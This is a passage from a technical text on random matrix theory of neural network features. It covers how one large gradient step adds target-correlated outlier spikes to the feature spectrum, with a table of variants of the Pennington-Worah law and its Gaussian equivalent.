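Moniri, Lee and colleagues proved a theorem of this form in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023). If η grows faster than n₁^((k−1)/(2k)) but more slowly than n₁^(k/(2k+2)), the features of fresh data equal the untrained features plus k rank-one matrices, up to a negligible error. The bulk therefore still follows the Pennington-Worah law, and k outliers appear above it.

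These outliers carry information about the target, unlike those that a nonzero mean or a large a₂ produces at initialisation. The k-th outlier follows the k-th power of p, which is correlated with the target. If η stays of order one, the new features contain only a linear function of the data. Larger steps add its square, then its cube. Ridge regression can use these powers to learn nonlinear parts of the target, which it cannot do with an untrained first layer when m is only proportional to n₀.

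Functions with zero mean derivative do not benefit in the same way. Their a₁ is zero, so the common step along b̂ vanishes to leading order.

The table lists what happens to the law or to its Gaussian equivalent when each assumption changes.

| Change | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Several activation functions in one layer | Law modified: equations average over the neurons | Adlam and colleagues |
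| Variances that depend on position | Equivalent survives with coefficients for each entry | Dabo and Male |
| Heavy-tailed or sparse weights | Law fails; moments determine a new limit | Guionnet and Piccolo |
| Rotation-invariant symmetric matrix instead of WX | Equivalent survives with symmetric noise | Speicher and Wendel |
| Complex-valued features | Equivalent survives with an added conjugate term | Kanazawa |
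| Self-attention | Equivalent extends to the attention matrix | Hayase and colleagues |
| n₁ and m of order n₀² | Equivalent can fail for losses other than squared error; conditional version holds | Wen and colleagues |
| One large gradient step on W | Bulk survives; outliers carry target information | Moniri and colleagues |
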